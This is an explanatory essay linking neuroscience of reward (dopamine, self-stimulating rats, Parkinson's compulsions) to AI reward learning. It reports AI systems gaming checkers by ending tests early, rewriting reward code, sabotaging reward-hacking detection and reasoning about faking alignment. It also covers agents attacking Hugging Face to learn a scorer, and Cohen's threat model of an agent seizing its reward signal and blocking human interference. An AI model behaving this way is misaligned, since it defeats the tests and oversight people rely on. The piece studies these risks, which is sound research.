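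The guarantee also fails if the AI discounts the future differently from the animal. Suppose Φ is 1 inside a certain room and 0 outside. With γ = 0.9, entering the room gives a reward of 0.9 and each later step inside gives −0.1. The discounted penalties total 0.9, so the animal gains nothing by going in. For an AI with γ = 0.5, the same penalties total only 0.1 after discounting, so it would gain 0.8 by going in and staying, which the animal had no reason to do. Masset and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how steeply they discount, so there may be no single γ to copy.

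A controlled experiment can remove some of the ambiguity. If an experimenter empties the cup, the error at the last step falls by 1 for all three learners, which shows that food is worth 1 more than no food at that point. The finch experiment works the same way. The computer distorted syllables at random, and the response to a later syllable didn't depend on whether the earlier one had been distorted. If the bird's prospects were otherwise the same, the difference in dopamine reflected a difference in reward. Recordings without such interventions can't separate reward from value as clearly.

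Testing an animal in several environments can also help researchers infer its reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that an inferred reward will carry over to a new environment, even when researchers can't identify the reward completely, if actions have sufficiently different effects across the tested environments.

### Cataloguing old drives

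Researchers could list the needs that mammals share and study the circuits behind each one, instead of deriving a formula from recordings. Mineault and colleagues mention food, water, sleep, sex, parental care and affection. They cite a proposal by Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay to treat human values as a combination of mammalian values, human thinking, and social and cultural evolution. Engineers could then give AI systems selected drives, or simulate agents with different combinations of them to see how they behave.

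Measuring the brain's reward function overlaps with Byrnes's plan to study the steering subsystem. The main advantage is that researchers can switch particular cells on and off, as Liu and colleagues did with the mouse neurons for loneliness. This lets them test directly whether a circuit produces a need, instead of guessing the need from the animal's choices.

To turn a list of drives into a usable reward function, a designer would still need to know how strong each drive is, when it fades and how it affects the others. Thirst stops almost completely after a drink, for example, while food stays somewhat rewarding because the body can store fat. Drives also change with age and social setting. Researchers don't know how people come to value money, which no innate circuit could recognise. It may gain value by predicting food and other basic rewards, as the light did for the monkey expecting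 juice.

Mineault and colleagues think social and homeostatic drives would make an AI less likely to turn the world into paperclips, but a homeostatic agent can still take extreme precautions to protect a modest goal.

### Wiring maps, natural behaviour and funding

Mineault and colleagues want detailed wiring maps that show which parts of the brain send signals to dopamine neurons. In fruit flies, such maps already help researchers trace different kinds of reward. A map could narrow the search for where the brain computes a reward, but researchers would still have to record from and manipulate the cells in those areas to learn what they do.

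They also recommend recording animals and people in more natural situations. Many human studies use gambling tasks that isolate a single mechanism and offer money as the reward, so they reveal little about affection or parental care. Combining data on natural behaviour, neural activity and brain wiring would give researchers more ways to rule out a wrong reward function.

Since the roadmap, the research organisation Astera Institute has committed more than $600 million over ten years (*Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program*, 2025). Tsao's team plans to make large-scale recordings across many stimuli and behaviours, then try to write patterns of activity into the brain to test its theories. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026), Astera co-founder Jed McCaleb announced more than $1 billion over the coming decade for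 brain-inspired artificial general intelligence. It's unclear whether this sum includes the earlier $600 million.

Little of this money seems aimed at the brain's reward function. Tsao's programme focuses on how the brain builds its internal model of the world. George's team plans to work on continual learning, memory and how an agent can tell which of its actions earned a reward. But McCaleb gives alignment as a reason for the work, and the new recording tools could help researchers who study motivation.

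## Whether a trained system wants its reward

We could know everything the brain rewards and still not know what an animal trained by those rewards wants. A rat that runs to the food cup might want the food or the signal that food sets off in its brain. It would normally run to the cup either way, but experimenters can separate the food from the signal by delivering the signal alone.

### Rats that pressed for current

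Olds and Milner let rats press a lever that sent a brief current into their own brains (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, 1954). The idea came by chance when Olds was giving a rat quarter-second pulses by hand as it wandered around an open space, and noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one, according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999). In his later experiments, some rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to the Macmillan textbook figure *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

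In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press a lever for either food or brain stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose the stimulation and starved themselves, while rats with electrodes in the septal area ate enough. An electrode excites many kinds of cell at once, so these experiments couldn't show which signal the rats were working for. In 2011 Ilana Witten and colleagues used light to activate only dopamine neurons, and rats learned to poke their noses into a port to trigger the light.

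A pellet stops causing a prediction error once the rat expects it, but direct stimulation might cause one every time. David Redish used this idea in a 2004 model of addictive drugs. If each dose adds at least 0.5 to the error and the learning rate is 0.2, the value of taking the drug rises by at least 0.1 per dose. It passes the value of a pellet after about ten doses and keeps rising. The model is probably too simple. It implies that cocaine always seems better than expected, so a rat that has already learned one cue for cocaine should readily learn a second cue presented alongside the first. When Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007, the rats learned little about the second cue.

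None of these rats sought the current before they had received any. This matters for the argument about AI because a system that can read might learn about its reward signal long before receiving it.

### Wanting without liking

The rats may not have enjoyed the current. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued for decades that pursuit and enjoyment depend on partly separate brain systems. He calls them "wanting", the pull that makes an animal work for something, and "liking", the pleasure of having it.

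Berridge measures how much an animal likes a taste by watching its face. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter liquids, much as human babies do. In 1998 he and Terry Robinson reported on rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without a feeding tube, but they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. In 2003 Susana Peciña, Berridge and others tested mice with about 70% more dopamine than usual in their synapses. These mice ran to a sweet reward faster than normal mice did, but they didn't show more signs of liking it.

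He and Elliot Valenstein had also used electrodes in 1991 to stimulate the hypothalamus of rats at sites where current made them eat. During the stimulation, the rats' facial reactions to sugar showed no extra liking and, if anything, more disgust. These reactions are only indirect evidence of what a rat feels, but all three experiments suggest that dopamine matters much more for wanting than for liking.

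People with brain electrodes can describe the difference. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported on a woman who had an electrode implanted for chronic pain. She stimulated herself for most of the day, neglected her family and tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged relatives to keep it from her, then demanded it back.

### Parkinson's drugs and compulsive gambling

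Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and doctors often treat it with *dopamine agonists*, drugs that act directly on the receptors for dopamine. Some patients who had never gambled started losing their savings. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) measured how common this was in 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. They looked for four compulsions and found at least one in 13.6% of patients:

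| Compulsion | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Buying | 5.7% |
| Gambling | 5.0% |
| Binge eating | 4.3% |
| Sexual behaviour | 3.5% |

Compulsions occurred in 17.1% of patients taking an agonist and 6.9% of the others. A survey at one point in time can't prove that the drugs caused the difference, since doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who also had more compulsions. But the difference remained after the team adjusted for age, and the compulsions often fade when a doctor lowers the dose. People who take the same drugs for restless legs sometimes develop compulsions too, so Parkinson's disease can't be the whole explanation.

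One plausible explanation is that the drug keeps stimulating the receptors when dopamine should dip after a loss. Michael Frank and colleagues found in 2004 that patients learned less from bad outcomes on their medication than off it. A bet that wins $1 with a 40% chance and otherwise loses $1 costs the gambler 20 cents on average. If losses count only half as much in learning, the bet seems to be worth 0.4 × $1 − 0.6 × $0.50 = $0.10, so the gambler learns to keep betting.

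A fault in the reward signal gave these patients a strong new pursuit, which many of them regretted, even though they, unlike the rats, hadn't taken control of the signal. A faulty reward could do the same to an artificial system that never tries to control its reward signal.

### Reward as something that shapes habits

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward usually isn't what a trained system wants. In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led up to it. That processing was about the rubbish, the bin and how to move the arm, not about the button, so the robot comes to pursue tidiness.

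Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button. It could press the button itself, but it can predict that this would strengthen button-pressing and turn the robot into a system that leaves rubbish on the floor. That is a bad outcome by the aims it already has. Turner thinks this is also why most people who know that heroin would be intensely rewarding don't seek it out.

Turner disputes the argument that training should eventually produce systems that want reward because it selects for systems that get a lot of it. He says that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as getting rubbish into the bin. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants, but it produced people who use contraception. He also dismisses the theorems proving that some algorithms must end up with the reward-maximising policy, because they assume that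 the learner tries every action often enough, and a robot that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself.

Turner's claim was about a system's main aim. He expected intelligent agents to care a little about reward, as people care somewhat about pleasure for its own sake. He limited the argument mostly to algorithms that adjust a policy without planning ahead.

### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

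Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Michael Cohen explains the reasoning in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards are consistent with the reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent could test this by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Its reward would then be 1, so it would conclude that its reward is the number the camera sees.

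Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how long the agent expects to continue. Suppose honest work keeps the number at 0.6, the agent loses at most one step's reward by running the test, and it gives the camera explanation a 1% chance. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4, far more than the 0.6 it risks. With five steps left, the gain is 0.02, so the agent should keep working.

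The argument depends on five assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally when uncertain and understands that information can be worth a cost.
- It doesn't start out treating the intended explanation as vastly more plausible than the other.
- Experiments are cheap.
- Its actions are powerful enough for it to gain lasting control of the signal.

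Cohen doesn't claim that the assumptions always hold. The third assumption fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is so much simpler than "I get reward when a computer on Earth records a win" that the program would never test which is true.

If all five are true, the agent needs to do more than hold up a piece of paper, because people would take the paper away. It does better by making sure nobody can ever interfere. Even then, it has a reason to raise its chance of keeping the maximum reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, for example by building defences against comets. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the researchers most fear that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

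The trainer can't easily fix this with better examples. If the trainer presses a button to mark a blocked camera's reading as invalid, the new data also fit a slightly longer explanation, "what the camera sees unless someone presses the button".

### What the two sides assume

The two arguments are partly about different machines. Cohen's agent receives its reward as an observation, predicts how much more each plan will bring, and picks the plan it predicts will bring the most. It is designed to want reward, and the only uncertainty is what it will take reward to be. Turner's robot has habits and aims formed by past rewards, but nothing in its design makes it seek more. Turner accepts that an idealised planner built to maximise reward would seize control of its reward signal, but he doubts that practical training produces such a planner.

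de Font Reaulx, in slides from 2026, describes a similar tension in theories of human reward. Reward has to be simple enough for innate signals to supply it, so that it can drive learning, but many theorists also want it to be what a person is trying to achieve. Dopamine fits the first role much better than the second.

Cohen and Turner also disagree about what to expect from better training methods. In the interview, Cohen responds to the comparison with evolution by saying that evolution is slow. It can only test people in the world as it is, and sperm banks haven't existed long enough to have much effect. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test policies in imagined situations, including ones where a new route to reward has replaced the usual one, and remove policies that don't take it. This is a good reply if developers train on such situations, but a weaker one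 if they don't. A developer who includes an imagined chance to seize the reward would also presumably penalise the system for taking it.

The brain evidence supports Turner on one point, that intelligence alone doesn't make a learner pursue its reward signal. People can plan far ahead and understand that drugs and electrodes are rewarding, and most still avoid them. The rats and Portenoy's patient show that this avoidance can easily break down once the learner has experienced the signal directly. Turner advises keeping the button away from a system until the system can predict what pressing it would do.

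A designer can also build the human kind of refusal into a planner. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call this "current-RF optimization": the agent scores imagined futures by its current reward function (RF). If one plan makes 5 paperclips and another makes none but rewrites the function so that it returns 1,000, the current function scores them 5 and 0, so the agent makes the paperclips. This doesn't by itself stop the agent from covering the camera, because that falsifies the function's input and leaves the function unchanged.

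Cohen's preferred remedies limit the agent in other ways. One is to seal it in a room with a human operator and have it care only about rewards it receives before the operator leaves, so that any reward from a plan to control the outside world would come too late to count. Another is a *quantiliser*, which imitates the best few per cent of what people would do. If people do something disastrous once in a million tries, a system that picks at random from the best 1% of human actions does it at most once in 10,000 tries. He would rather developers used only plain imitation, which he considers safer than any of these.

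### One update in a language model

Neither the robot nor the magic box looks much like a language model in training. A common method, *group-relative policy optimisation*, which researchers at the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has the model write several answers to the same question. It then computes an *advantage* for each:

```
advantage = (reward - average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
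```

Suppose the model writes four answers to a programming problem and an automatic checker gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes every word of the first and fourth answers more probable in that context and every word of the other two less probable. If all four answers had passed, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

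The advantage resembles a dopamine neuron's prediction error in that fully expected success produces no learning. But the expectation is the average score of other attempts at the same question. No critic updates the estimate partway through an answer, and a useful line and a pointless one in the same answer get the same +1.

The first answer might solve the problem while the fourth just prints the output that the tests check for. Both get +1. If the fourth answer included the thought "the checker only looks at these three cases", training strengthens that thought too, so Turner's mechanism reinforces a way of cheating.

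Training can make cheating common even if the model rarely cheats at first. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, cheating always succeeds, and the model cheats in 2% of its answers. The average reward is then 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.314. A cheat scores 0.686 above this, while honest attempts score, on average, 0.014 below it. Even a model that cheated in only one of every 1,000 answers would cheat about 40 times if it gave four answers to each of 10,000 problems, and training would reinforce those cheats. The argument that a robot will never try the dangerous action is therefore weaker for systems that practise on this scale.

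### What a brain has that this training lacks

Unlike a rat, which tastes its food, a language model normally never receives its reward as an input. The reward affects the model only through changes to its weights after the answer is finished. Cohen's picture of an agent that observes its reward therefore doesn't fit language models well, although a model might guess what earned a high score, and a coding agent can often see whether its tests passed.

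Most of a language model's behaviour also comes from pretraining. In July 2026 Byrnes was still arguing that language models are mostly powered by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. A model therefore starts reward training with an idea of what reward is, because its pretraining text includes material on reinforcement learning and fiction about machines that cheat. In 2022 Turner reasoned that thoughts about reward couldn't be strengthened early on because the system wouldn't have any. He has since said he overlooked that a language model can have them from the start. He now considers it more likely than he did that a model could come to seek reward, though he still doesn't expect it to happen without special training.

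The reward itself comes from outside the model, either from a program that checks the answer or from another network trained to judge it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe every such source as a compression of what people want. A valid proof and an invented argument may get the same score, and hard training pushes the model towards whichever is cheaper to produce. They sort the resulting tricks by what the model exploits:

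- It can exploit surface features that tend to score well, such as length or flattery.
- It can reach a correct answer by a shortcut and make up the reasoning.
- It can learn the weaknesses of a particular judge.
- It can change the tests, tools or logs that the score depends on.

Their survey presents this as an escalation that comes with greater capability. That reasonably describes what researchers have seen, but the compression idea doesn't predict when a given model will move from one kind of trick to the next.

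Many training methods also subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its original behaviour. If a cheat earns a reward of 1 but requires wording so unusual that the penalty is 1.2, training does not favour it. The brain has no obvious counterpart to this comparison with an earlier copy of itself. Another difference is that a language model has no body whose needs change how much a reward is worth.

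The last difference, that a rat keeps learning while a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, has exceptions. In September 2025 the company Cursor described a code-completion model that it retrained several times a day on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. In Cursor's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and making no suggestion earns 0, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Even this model has fixed weights between updates. Most deployed systems receive no reward at all, so a model that "seeks reward" in use can only be behaving as it would if someone were grading it.

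### When a model learns to cheat

The most direct evidence about what reward hacking does to a model comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through specially written documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reward on real Anthropic coding tasks they knew were open to these cheats. One cheat was to end the program early with a code that means "success", so that the tests never ran.

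The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it about its goals, about half of its answers contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

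Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. Another remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

In this last result, the checker rewarded the same cheats in both versions, but the context changed what cheating meant. A model that cheats against its instructions seems to become more like the characters who do that in its training text, while a model that cheats with permission mostly doesn't. This supports Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever led to it, and it would be hard to explain if the model had simply come to want a high score. The result is still worrying, because reward also strengthened sabotage.

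The researchers also set up the experiment to make cheating likely. They supplied the knowledge and picked vulnerable tasks, so the percentages aren't an estimate of how often ordinary training goes wrong.

In an unplanned case in July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on cybersecurity tasks attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This doesn't show that they valued the score for its own sake, because an agent that only wanted to finish its task would also need to know what counted as finished.

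### A different fault for each training signal

Byrnes, in *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), proposes that each kind of training leaves its own characteristic fault:

| What the training rewards or imitates | Typical fault | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating text | Human vices such as spite and jealousy | Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, which urged a journalist to leave his wife |
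| Approval from people | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| An automatic checker | Satisfying the letter of a request by any means | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Approval from another language model | Lying where the judge is easy to fool | Models that overstate what they have done on hard tasks |

He reasons that a random policy is useless but not spiteful or sly, so any recognisable fault must have a source, most likely a stage of training. Since developers now combine automatic checkers with AI judges, he expects models to infer from context which is grading them and to misbehave in ways that depend on the grader.

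One reader asked how imitation alone could explain why the Bing chatbot was so much worse than other models of the time. Another pointed out that people often grade answers with the same written criteria as AI judges, so the second and fourth faults should overlap. Byrnes agreed that they could. He also says that he relies on other people's reports about language models and is describing behaviour, not hidden motives.

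In the Anthropic experiment, an automatic checker supplied the reward, so by Byrnes's table the model should have become a literal-minded optimiser. But it also showed malice, which belongs in the table's first row, probably because reward training acts on what the model has already learned by imitation. Byrnes allows for mixtures, and his table is more useful as a guide to which fault to look for first than as a list of separate causes.

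It also shows how much these systems differ from the brain as Byrnes sees it. In his view, innate drives supply the pressure that shapes learning, whereas in a language model that pressure comes from whatever checker or judge the developer chose for that batch of training.

### Testing for a desire for reward

Most of what people call reward hacking is compatible with both positions on whether a trained system wants its reward. A model that prints the expected output may want the score, or it may have learned to complete such tasks this way. Its written reasoning is also ambiguous. In "To get a higher reward, I should do this", the reward could be a final aim or a means to something else, or the phrase could loosely mean "to do well".

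Turner suggests testing whether a system seeks reward by offering it a choice between a higher reward with the task undone and the task done with no reward. He would count it as a reward seeker if it chose the higher reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself, without anyone having told it or shown it how to put reward first.

In a 2024 experiment that came close to this, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of increasingly serious tricks, beginning with flattery, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It rewrote the code in well under 1% of trials. Since the model had learned to exploit every earlier task, this low rate suggests that tampering wasn't its main aim. But nobody had trained it to tamper, so we might have expected it never to do so.

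A model can acquire something like a desire for reward if developers teach it one. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained a model on invented documents about flaws in the networks that score its answers, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws. It also exploited others it had only read about, so it had learned a general aim of doing whatever would score well according to the documents.

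Whether a trained system wants its reward affects which safeguards would work. Redwood Research's plan to satisfy an AI with a guaranteed high score depends on the AI wanting the score. A system that has come to want tasks finished, or to see itself as a cheat, would have no reason to stop once it had the score.
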